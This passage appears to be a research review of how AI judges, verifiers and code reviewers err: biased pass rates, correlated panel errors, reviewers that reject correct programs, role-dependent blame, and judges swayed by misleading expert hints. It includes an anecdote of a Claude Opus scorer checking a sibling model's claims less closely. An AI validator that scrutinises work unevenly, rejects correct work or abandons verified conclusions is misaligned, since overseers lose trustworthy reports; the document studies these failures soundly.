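If a judge's two rates are known, its pass rate can still reveal how good a system is. Suppose 80% of a system's outputs are valid and the judge has a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. It passes 96% of the valid outputs and 75% of the invalid ones:

pass rate = 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.918

The judge reports 91.8%, nearly 12 points too high. Solving the same equation for the true share gives

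true share = (pass rate + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1) = 0.168 ÷ 0.21 = 0.80

This correction is fragile because dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the pass rate by almost five. With about 900 comments per model, as in this experiment, the standard error of the pass rate is about 0.9 points, so the standard error of the corrected share is about 4 points. If TPR and TNR add up to 1, the judge accepts valid and invalid work equally often and the formula divides by zero.

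The correction also assumes that the judge treats every system alike, which is doubtful if judges are lenient toward their own family. Suppose the judge catches only 15% of a sibling's invalid outputs. If 80% of the sibling's outputs are valid, its pass rate is 93.8%, and the formula, still using a TNR of 25%, corrects this to 89.5%. Two equally good systems would still differ by almost ten points after a correction meant to remove the bias.

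Jain and colleagues fit the equation to all 196 pass rates at once (14 judges by 14 systems). They estimate 42 unknowns, which are each system's true share and each judge's TPR and TNR, and penalise estimates that differ from the human labels. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for five systems, the average error in predicting the sixth was 1.2 points.

That is a good result, but the task was fairly easy because five of the six systems had true shares between 92.8% and 95.4%. Even without judges, predicting each system's share as the average of the other five would give an average error of 2.3 points. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rates are a strong assumption, and that a judge's ability to spot a fault may depend on which model made it. They could check this directly with their labelled data by calculating each judge's TNR separately for siblings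 and outsiders.

### When two verdicts count as one

A second validator helps less if it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose half of all answers are right, and a validator accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An answer it accepts has an 82% chance of being right. If a second validator with the same acceptance rates but independent errors also accepts the answer, that chance rises to 95%. If the second always gives the same verdict as the first, the chance stays at 82%. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, both among right answers and among wrong ones, it is 88%.

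A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss for a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Two judges count as two votes when r is 0 and as one when r is 1. This count measures how much independent information the votes contain, so it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People disagreed about some of the pairs, so an "error" can be a reasonable minority view.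 But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a system that labels products for online shops, uses 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on pairs of answers where a reference label marks the better one. The results differ on how much the model family matters.

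| Panel | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges (Kohli) | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.6 |
| Three Gemini models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 only (Hossain and colleagues) | none | 0.56 | 1.4 |

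Three strong models from three companies were worth 1.4 votes. Kohli's most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also came from different companies. Model family makes a clear difference in *SynthAVE*, but a same-family pair there can be one model with two prompts.

Errors may be growing more alike as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a study of more than 350 models, summarised in Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time. If they chose at random among three wrong options, they would do so 33% of the time.

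Some of this correlation could come from faulty answer keys. If three perfect judges are scored against a key with errors, they will all be marked wrong on exactly the same items, and the formula will count them as a single vote. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 agreed with the key on 92% of the pairs, so even a few percent of bad labels could account for much of their shared error. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of false labels by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the average correlation barely changed. But they used ten weaker judges, which were wrong far more often, so a few bad labels would matter less. This makes the figure of 1.4 votes less certain.

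More independence doesn't always make a panel more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six leading ones, the number of effective votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. On one set of questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models from different companies. On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% to their 68.0%. A judge that votes at random also makes independent errors, so independence only helps if the judges are reasonably good.

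These correlations are between two judges of the same text, while Lu and colleagues compared a verifier with the solver whose work it checks. An outside verifier may still be the better choice, even if judges from different companies often err together. But the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that their errors are independent. A developer can measure the overlap directly by collecting wrong answers from each proposer and counting how many each validator accepts.

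### Unequal scrutiny

A validator can also favour one system by checking more of the other's claims. Suppose two systems each make 100 claims, 20 of them false. The validator checks all of the first system's claims and a random quarter of the second's, and makes no mistakes. It reports 20 false claims by the first system and five by the second. Each report is accurate, but the first system appears to make four times as many false claims. Dividing by the number of claims checked shows that both have the same error rate, 20%.

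The evidence that AI validators do this in practice is a single anecdote. A programmer spent a week comparing Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet on the same software project, and used another copy of Claude Opus to score them. The scorer checked Sonnet's claims against the project's records in detail and found real faults, but mostly accepted Opus's claims without checking them. When the programmer asked whether it was scrutinizing both equally, it answered that it wasn't. The same checks on Opus's work then turned up similar faults, including a reference to a saved version of the code that didn't exist.

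This account can't show that a shared model family was the cause. Both competing models came from Anthropic, the scorer could identify each one, and it may have checked Opus less because Opus is known as the stronger model. The programmer also asked a leading question, and a model's answer about its own fairness is poor evidence either way.

To test a validator for bias, researchers could plant the same false claims in the work of two systems and record which claims the validator checks and which it rejects. Swapping the systems' names would show whether the validator gives less scrutiny to a system from its own model family or to one with a better reputation. Checking one system more closely can be sensible if it makes more mistakes, but the raw numbers of faults found are then not comparable. A fair comparison requires applying the same fixed list of checks to both systems and recording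 every check, including those that found nothing.

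## A code reviewer that rejects correct code

Most of the verifiers and judges in the previous section accepted too much faulty work. Language models that check whether a program meets its written specification often make the opposite mistake and reject programs that work.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured this on more than 700 short Python tasks from the public sets HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a specification and two programs, one correct and one with a bug. Five models read the specification with one of the programs and decided, without running any code, whether the program met it. People wrote the correct programs, so the study tests validators on their own rather than one AI system against another.

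Jin and Chen used three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, and the second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives the results on MBPP, the largest set. In each cell, the first figure is the share of correct programs the model rejected, and the second is the share of faulty programs it accepted.

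| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% / 3.7% | 74.1% / 0.0% | 87.9% / near 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% / 10.3% | 35.1% / 11.1% | 39.6% / 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% / 6.6% | 55.7% / 6.9% | 62.3% / 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7% / 3.6% | 91.9% / 0.4% | 88.2% / 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% / 5.3% | 47.8% / 7.1% | 74.3% / 4.3% |

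On all three sets, every model rejected more correct programs when it had to explain its verdict and fix the code than when it gave only a verdict. False acceptances fell in all but one of the 15 combinations of model and set. Asking for an explanation but no fix had less consistent effects. It made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter, hardly changed Gemini and Claude on MBPP, and made Mistral more lenient.

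The other two sets show the same general pattern, though the rates differ. With the verdict-only prompt, false rejections on HumanEval ranged from 25.6% for Gemini to 57.3% for Llama. QuixBugs had the highest rates of false acceptance, up to 40% for Mistral, but it has only 40 tasks, so each program changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

### Did the reviewers get better or only stricter?

On MBPP, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix cut its false acceptances from 19 to almost none, but raised its false rejections from 184 to 451. It therefore rejected about 14 more correct programs for each extra faulty one it caught. Half the programs in the experiment were faulty. If only one in ten had been, the same error rates would have meant about 126 more false rejections for each extra faulty program caught.

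Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), worked out from the MBPP rates, show what changed.

| Model | d′, verdict only | d′, with fix | c, verdict only | c, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | at most 1.9 | −0.7 | about −2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.7 | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 0.9 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

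(A hit rate of exactly 100% would make d′ infinite, so GPT-4o's figures use the usual correction, which adds half an item to each count.)

All five models became more inclined to reject programs, and none became better at telling correct programs from faulty ones. The small drops in d′ could be due to chance. These figures don't support Jin and Chen's suggestion that richer prompts lead models to audit code more deeply.

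This may be because the model gives its verdict before it writes the explanation and the fix, so only the request for them can have affected the verdict. The third prompt also describes only what to do after a "no", which may suggest to the model that a "no" is expected.

In an earlier experiment, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) tested prompts that put the analysis first and don't ask for a fix. One has the model summarise what the specification requires, describe what the code does, and then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 14.6%. But the experiment included only correct programs, so a model that approved everything would have had a perfect score. The prompt may have improved GPT-4o's judgement or only made it more lenient.

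### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

Suppose one program in ten is faulty and GPT-4o reviews the programs with the error rates it had on MBPP. A bare "no" raises the chance that a program is faulty from 10% to 23%. A "no" with an explanation and a fix raises it only to 11%, because GPT-4o rejects nearly every program this way. A programmer would probably find the "no" with an explanation and a fix more convincing.

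The explanations for false rejections also resemble reports of real bugs. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these explanations by main complaint. In 48.2%, the model claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. The model added a requirement that wasn't in the specification in another 14.1%, alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where "less than or equal" was needed) in 13.2%, and misread the specification in 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

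Some of the false rejections may have come from unfamiliar code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that all its judges underrated the correctness of human-written programs, perhaps because such code looks less natural to a language model. But this can't explain the effect of the prompts, since all three were tested on the same programs.

Jin and Chen then had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. On MBPP, of roughly 1,000 verdicts per model, the explain-and-fix prompt produced 97 contradictory or unclear explanations from Gemini, 89 from Claude and 17 from GPT-4o. Asking for a fix led to more of these explanations from Claude and GPT-4o, but reduced Gemini's count on MBPP from 141 to 97. GPT-4o's count may be too low, because it was grading its own explanations.

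In 93% of the cases where GPT-4o's verdict contradicted its explanation, it rejected the program but described the code as correct. In 88% of Gemini's contradictions, it accepted the program but pointed out defects. A programmer who reads only the verdict would miss Gemini's warnings, and one who reads the explanation would have reason to doubt GPT-4o's rejections.

A model can correctly reject a faulty program and still misidentify the bug. GPT-4o compared the models' explanations for their correct rejections with the known symptom and bug type. Depending on the model and the set, the explanations matched the symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, but the bug type in only 38% to 75%.

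Both results need some discounting. The test of symptoms used only a few kinds, such as wrong output, a crash or a program that never stops, so an explanation that merely predicts wrong output will often match. The test of bug types may be too harsh. In one example, a function that counts digits stops when the remaining number is 12 instead of 0. The explanation identified this error and gave the correct stopping condition, so a programmer could have fixed the bug from it. It still counted as a misdiagnosis because it described the problem as missing logic, while the official label was a wrong value.

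### The Fix-guided Verification Filter

A proposed fix is easier to test than an explanation. If the original program is faulty and the fix repairs it, some input should make the two versions behave differently. Jin and Chen built their Fix-guided Verification Filter on this idea.

When a reviewer rejects a program and supplies a fix, the filter prompts GPT-4o to write extra tests that stay within the specification and its examples. It then runs the original and the fixed program on these tests and the benchmark's own.

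| Original program | Fixed program | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| passes | passes, with the same outputs | accept, because the fix was unnecessary |
| passes | fails | accept, because the fix broke working code |
| fails | passes | reject, because the fix repaired a real fault |
| fails | fails | unresolved |

In the unresolved case, the extra tests may check for something the specification doesn't require, or the fix may be wrong too. The filter falls back on the benchmark's tests, and the reviewer judges again after being shown the failed tests. After two unresolved rounds, the rejection stands.

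Suppose a specification asks for the largest number in a list, and the reviewer rejects a working program because it would crash on an empty list. The fix adds a check for empty lists. If the specification rules out empty lists, the tests shouldn't include one, so both programs pass and the filter overturns the rejection. If the original program had returned the smallest number, it would have failed tests that the fix passed, and the rejection would have stood. The filter doesn't check the reviewer's stated reason, so a rejection can stand even if that reason is wrong.

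These are the average error rates of the five models with the explain-and-fix prompt, before and after the filter.

| Set | False rejections, before | False rejections, after | False acceptances, before | False acceptances, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

Unlike the longer prompts, the filter improved sensitivity. On MBPP, d′ rose from 1.3 to 2.2 for Claude and from 0.8 to 2.8 for Llama. This is expected, because running the programs supplies information the reviewer didn't have.

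These figures are somewhat noisy. Gemini's false acceptances fell slightly on two sets, which the filter can't cause because it only turns rejections into acceptances. The rates before the filter also differ from those in the first experiment, although the prompt was the same. For example, Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval was 36.0% in the first experiment and 46.0% here. But the fall in false rejections is much too large and consistent for this noise to explain.

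A more serious problem is that the filter uses the benchmark's tests, which correct programs should pass and most faulty ones fail. Anyone who has those tests could run the original program on them and skip the reviewer. A reviewer that only reads code is most useful where no such tests exist, and there the filter would depend on generated tests. Jin and Chen didn't measure how well it works with those alone.

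### When the tests are wrong or incomplete

Generated tests can fail correct programs. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), an AI system wrote tests to expose faults in students' programs. Only 66% of the tests did so properly, while 24% also failed the reference solution and 10% showed no difference between the two programs. If each test had an independent 24% chance of failing a correct program, five tests would wrongly reject one about three times in four. Tests that stay close to a specification may well be better, but faulty tests are a likely reason the filter still rejected 28.9% of the correct MBPP programs.

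Some faulty checkers are easy to catch. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checkers that AI models had written to assess the work of AI agents. Depending on the configuration, 87.9% to 96.0% of the checkers' false rejections came from those that rejected every test case for their task. Running a checker on one piece of work known to be good would expose this failure.

Incomplete tests cause the opposite error. If no test exercises a real fault in the original program, the original and fixed programs produce the same test results, and the filter overturns a correct objection. On QuixBugs, false acceptances rose by 2.5 percentage points, or one program, for four of the five models. Jin and Chen attribute this to the set's shallow tests. The risk is probably higher in ordinary software, where a fault may appear only with rare inputs or under attack, and where code often can't run without the rest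 of the system. When the tests show no difference, it would be safer to report the objection as unconfirmed and let a person decide.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a review system with a different burden of proof, which drops a comment only if the code change directly contradicts it. In its developers' own evaluation, 25% to 38% of the system's comments were right (precision), and it found 12% to 20% of the known problems (recall). Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 found at least 23% of the problems, but at most 8% of its comments were right.

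### OpenAI's 2024 critic

OpenAI ran into the same trade-off two years earlier. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that points out problems in code written by ChatGPT. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into the code, described them, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

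CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than programmers who reviewed the code by themselves. Those programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and raised more trivial complaints than they did. Programmers who worked with CriticGPT wrote reviews about as thorough as the ones it produced alone, with fewer nonexistent problems.

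The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining. The system searched over 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest total of predicted rating and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also invented more. Changing the bonus is much like moving the criterion. The training did more than move the criterion, because CriticGPT had both higher precision and higher recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

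McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When the critic found a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers that poorly. So the critic found real problems that the first rater had missed, but about three quarters of its objections weren't confirmed as serious. In some of the 24% of cases, people may have agreed because the critique persuaded them.

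When OpenAI later built its Codex reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues found that access to the whole repository and the ability to run code helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. They decide whether a comment is worth posting by its expected value:

value = P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes. A comment is then worth posting when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would waste ten hours, a 2.5% chance is enough. A reviewer that is usually wrong can therefore be worth having for severe faults, but not for minor ones.

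Current products balance precision and recall differently. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compared 15 AI review tools and found a median precision of 63.4% and a median recall of 35.5%. CodeRabbit ranked first in recall and fourteenth in precision, while Graphite ranked fourteenth in recall and second in precision.

### Strict about programs, lenient about feedback

In the previous section, a typical judge of programming feedback caught at most a quarter of the invalid comments, with a d′ of roughly 1.1 and a criterion of roughly 1.2. With the verdict-only prompt on MBPP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a d′ of 1.3 and a criterion of −0.9. The two distinguish good work from bad about equally well, but the feedback judge leans toward accepting work and Claude leans toward rejecting it.

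The prompts probably account for part of this difference. Jin and Chen's prompt tells the model it is a senior engineer who specialises in code review, and requires more work only after a "no". Jain and colleagues presented the feedback as coming from a teaching assistant, included the assistant's corrected program, and began their worked example with a comment marked valid, though they did warn that comments might be invalid. Trębacz and colleagues changed their reviewer's balance of precision and recall only by changing its instructions, which ranged from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

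The tasks differ too. A program has to work on every valid input, so one suspected fault is enough to reject it. A comment about a program already known to be wrong will usually sound plausible. A model that too readily believes code is faulty will reject working programs and also approve comments that report imaginary bugs, so the same tendency could cause both errors. Nobody has tested this directly, and it can't fully explain the errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged answers to mathematics and general reasoning questions, and 60% to 65% of the best three judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers.

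A direct test would ask the same model about the same programs and change only the question, from whether the code meets the specification to whether a reported fault is real. If the model rejected correct programs and also accepted false fault reports about them, the two errors would have a common cause.

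## Auditors that turn stricter or more lenient with role and context

The same model can validate strictly in one setting and leniently in another. Four experiments from 2026 show this by keeping the work under review fixed and varying the validator's role, the record attached to the work, an earlier audit in the conversation, and a hint about the verdict.

### Who gets the blame for a failure

When a program times out, the agent that wrote it may blame a slow server, while the agent that reviews it blames the code. Psychologists call this pattern actor-observer asymmetry, in which people explain their own failures by circumstances and other people's by character or ability. Averaged over many human studies, the difference is close to zero, though it tends to appear for negative events. In one experiment in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, 22% of observers' explanations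 referred to a person's lasting traits, compared with 10% of people's explanations of their own behavior.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, looked for the same asymmetry in language models. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 short records of failed tasks in which the cause of the failure was deliberately unclear. In one, an agent asked to "clean up" some code deletes the unused functions, which may not be what the request meant. The cause could be the vague request or the agent's failure to ask for clarification. The agent works for a human user in half the records and follows instructions from another agent, the planner, in the other half.

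Six models read each record twice, prompted once as the agent that had done the work and once as a reviewer of another agent's work. Each time, the model had to pick one main cause, either the executing agent's mistake or something outside that agent's control. The table shows how often each model picked the agent's mistake, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Planner cases, as executor | Planner cases, as auditor | Human-user cases, as executor | Human-user cases, as auditor |
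|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 65% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 56% | 73% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37% | 55% | 80% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% | 62% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35% | 61% | 55% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 32% | 53% | 77% | 92% |

Every model blamed the executing agent more often when acting as the auditor. Li and colleagues say that changing the role produces the predicted flip in over 20% of cases for most models, but some of those flips must be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Flips in the opposite direction, which occurred in 1% to 10% of cases, roughly indicate how many. Subtracting them leaves an effect of 13 to 26 percentage points in the planner cases and 4 to 25 in the human-user cases. The smallest effect, for GPT-5.1, comes from five flips in the predicted direction and one in the opposite direction, so it could be noise.

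The cases have no right answer, so they show that the role changes the verdict but not which role gets closer to the truth. A model whose verdicts are consistent across roles isn't necessarily fair, either. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in at least 95 of the 100 human-user cases, whichever role it had, even though it had written those cases so that either side could be at fault.

The two prompts also differ in more than identity, since a reviewer has a different job. *Belief in Authority* (2026) uses a panel of judges and changes only the name of one judge's role, from "General Public" to one of nine titles such as Judge, Expert or Supervisor.

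### Training both roles toward the same answer

Li and colleagues then built cases in which the cause of any error was known. In each case, a first step retrieves evidence and a second step reasons from it to an answer. The second step is labeled at fault if the answer is wrong even though the necessary evidence is present, and not at fault if that evidence is missing. A third label covers correct answers. The questions came from FinQA, which is about financial reports, and Spider, which asks for database queries.

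The training method ReTAS (Reasoning via Thesis-Antithesis-Synthesis) teaches a model to question its first reaction. GPT-5.1 writes example reasoning in three steps. The thesis is the reaction that the role invites, such as an executor's claim that information is missing. The antithesis checks that reaction against the evidence. The synthesis names the cause and the next action, which is to search again, revise the answer or confirm it. GPT-5.1 writes two examples for each case, one as a defensive executor and one as a critical reviewer, and both must end with the same correct cause.

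The small model Qwen3-4B first learns to imitate these examples. It then practises on the cases, and training reinforces the attempts that score best on

reward = 1 × correct format + 2 × correct cause + 4 × correct answer

Nothing in the reward compares the two roles directly. They come to agree because training pushes both toward the same label.

| Qwen3-4B | FinQA, cause correct | FinQA, predicted flips | Spider, cause correct | Spider, predicted flips |
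|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roles only | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Two roles and a three-step prompt | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| After ReTAS training | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

Without the reward for naming the correct cause, predicted flips on FinQA rose from 5.4% to 16.8%, so rewarding correct answers alone isn't enough to remove the effect of the role.

The trained model's diagnosis still depended on its role in 12.4% of FinQA cases and 21.9% of Spider cases, but most of those changes no longer ran in the predicted direction. ReTAS therefore removed much of the directional bias but less of the inconsistency. The figures from before training may also overstate the bias, because the prompts asked for a *defensive* executor and a *critical* observer, and following those instructions would produce the predicted difference. The ambiguous cases are a better test because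 their prompts don't ask for either attitude. In the planner cases of that test, training on FinQA cut Qwen3-4B's flips in the predicted direction from 29% to 11%.

ReTAS's accuracy on Spider is less impressive than it looks. About 65% of the evaluation cases are labeled "correct", so a model that always gave that label would beat ReTAS. If the score covers only the failures, a model that always blamed the executor would be right 77% of the time. On FinQA, ReTAS beats the equivalent baselines.

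### A longer record makes some auditors stricter

AI agents often submit their work with an account of how they did it. A detailed account might reassure an auditor that someone has already checked the work, or it might give the auditor more claims to doubt. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues tested both possibilities.

An assistant recommends a restaurant that has to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. The auditor sees the candidates, excerpts from reviews and the recommendation, and accepts or rejects it. Each of the 19 tasks has one correct recommendation and one that fails a single criterion, and the auditor can always see the evidence of the failure. Five models judged both recommendations three times under each of four conditions: no record of the assistant's work, a four-step summary, a detailed account of every criterion, and a detailed account that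 also claims to have rechecked one criterion. The records came from templates and were worded just as confidently for wrong recommendations as for right ones, so they gave no information about which recommendation was correct.

These are the combined results when the review excerpts didn't name the restaurant they described.

| Record | Faulty work rejected | Correct work rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
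| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a recheck | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The records made some auditors much more likely to reject, rather than more gullible. Between no record and the longest one, the false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Gemma 3 27B. It also rose from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, but these increases could be due to chance.

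Chen and colleagues conclude that only the criterion moved, but the evidence for a stable d′ is weak. Without a record, the auditors missed four of about 285 faulty recommendations (1.4%). With a detailed record, they missed none. If they had missed four again, d′ would have dropped to about 1.9. The records clearly caused more false alarms and no extra misses, but it isn't clear that the auditors could still tell correct work from faulty work equally well. The experiment also can't show whether a polished record would hide a fault that is hard to see.

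Missing restaurant names caused part of the problem. In about 60% of the false rejections in this condition, the auditor complained that it couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. When the researchers added the names, this complaint disappeared, and Qwen's false rejections with the longest record fell from 96% to 65%. But longer records still made three of the auditors stricter. Gemma's false rejections, for example, rose from 5% without a record to 30% with the longest. In many of the remaining objections, the auditors treated a criterion that no review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed.

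Checking confidence scores wouldn't reveal the worst of these errors. Qwen reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was 15.7 points lower for wrong rejections than for correct acceptances.

### An earlier audit makes some verifiers more lenient

Jin and Chen found that asking a reviewer to fix a program in the same reply made it reject more correct programs. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, placed the repair earlier in the conversation. Their verifiers checked worked solutions to mathematics problems for errors. Before the verifier received a solution, the conversation contained its own complete audit and repair of a different problem. The request to check the new solution was identical in every condition.

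In a control conversation, the model restated a problem in its own words, at about the same length. Compared with this control, the earlier audit lowered false rejections by 4.0 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 3.6 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 8.8 for Ministral-3-14B. The reduction appeared with all five wordings of the request and ranged from 2.8 to 11.5 points.

The next table compares the earlier audit with no earlier conversation. The values of d′ and c are worked out from the published rates.

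| Model | Correct solutions rejected | Faulty solutions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 90.8% → 90.5% | 2.2 → 2.3 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 90.1% → 88.5% | 2.0 → 2.1 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 96.9% → 95.7% | 1.4 → 1.4 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

The criterion moved toward leniency in all 15 combinations of model and wording. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found no reliable change in d′, but their test for d′ is only half as sensitive, so they don't rule out a small gain.

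Greater leniency was probably an improvement here, because the verifiers were already too strict. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false rejections and judged 41 wrong. Eight were defensible on a stricter reading, and one pointed to a likely mistake in the answer key. In one of the 41, Ministral confirmed that 5 × 6 × 10 is 300 but rejected the solution for how it handled the units.

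Mazaheri and Mazaheri don't claim to know the mechanism. The models may have been picking up the tone of the earlier verdict, since most of the Qwen models' earlier audits had found nothing wrong. If so, an earlier audit that did find an error should make the next one stricter. With Ministral, it made the next one more lenient at every wording, and false rejections fell by a further 4 to 6 points. The Qwen models showed no such consistent effect, though this was a poor test for the 27B model because 37 of its 50 "repairs" still declared the faulty solution correct.

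Some versions of the conversation attributed the earlier audit to the verifier, and others attributed it to another model. This made almost no difference for the Qwen models, whose results for all versions of the earlier audit were within about 0.7 points of one another. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on the model treating the repair as its own.

The direction of the effect varies between models. The researchers chose three models whose verdicts responded to framing and set aside two Gemma 4 models that didn't respond even to a plain instruction to be stricter or more lenient. One of those two rejected correct solutions slightly more often after the earlier audit, by 1.6 points. When the researchers let the Qwen models reason at length, false rejections fell to about 6%. The earlier audit then lowered them by only 1.1 to 1.3 points, though that is about the same proportion as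 before.

### Hints that contradict the judge

Some validators can investigate by running code, querying a database or searching the web. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability protects them from a misleading hint. Four judges decided whether other agents had completed their tasks, and automatic checks supplied the ground truth. Each judge first assessed the work three times without a hint, and the majority result counted as its verdict. It then judged the same work again with a note that attributed the opposite verdict to an expert.

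The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that the hint overturned. A hint of failure can turn a correct pass into a false rejection, and a hint of success can turn a correct fail into a false acceptance.

| Tasks | Correct passes overturned by a hint of failure | Correct fails overturned by a hint of success |
|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench Postgres (databases) | 61% | 34% |
| AJ-Bench Filesystem (organising files) | 50% | 18% |
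| AJ-Bench Deep Search (web research) | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 21% | 36% |

Brown and colleagues read the first four rows as a genuine bias toward condemning work, though part of the pattern may have a more innocent explanation. One confirmed fault is enough to show that work is bad, but no number of successful checks quite proves that it's good, so a correct pass is easier to doubt than a correct fail. This would also fit the exception, SWE-bench Verified, where the agents had usually left passing tests behind. Those tests give a judge evidence for resisting a hint that the work failed, and for changing its verdict when a hint says the work succeeded. Brown and colleagues suggest a similar role for the tests, and add that the judges may have seen this popular benchmark in training.

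In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 were there and correct, and then failed the agent out of deference to the expert. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models classify harmful reversals like this one. The panel found that the judge had reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it in 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's. (Opus 4.7 was also on the panel and broke its ties.) The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented a fault.

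The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they took more steps to investigate. Difficult cases take more steps, and a judge is likely to be less sure of them, so this doesn't show that investigation itself makes a judge suggestible.

Since the hint always opposed the judge's first verdict, it was true whenever the judge had been wrong. The published counts therefore show how well each judge told true hints from false ones.

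| Judge | Follows a false hint | Follows a true hint | Accuracy without hints | Accuracy with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
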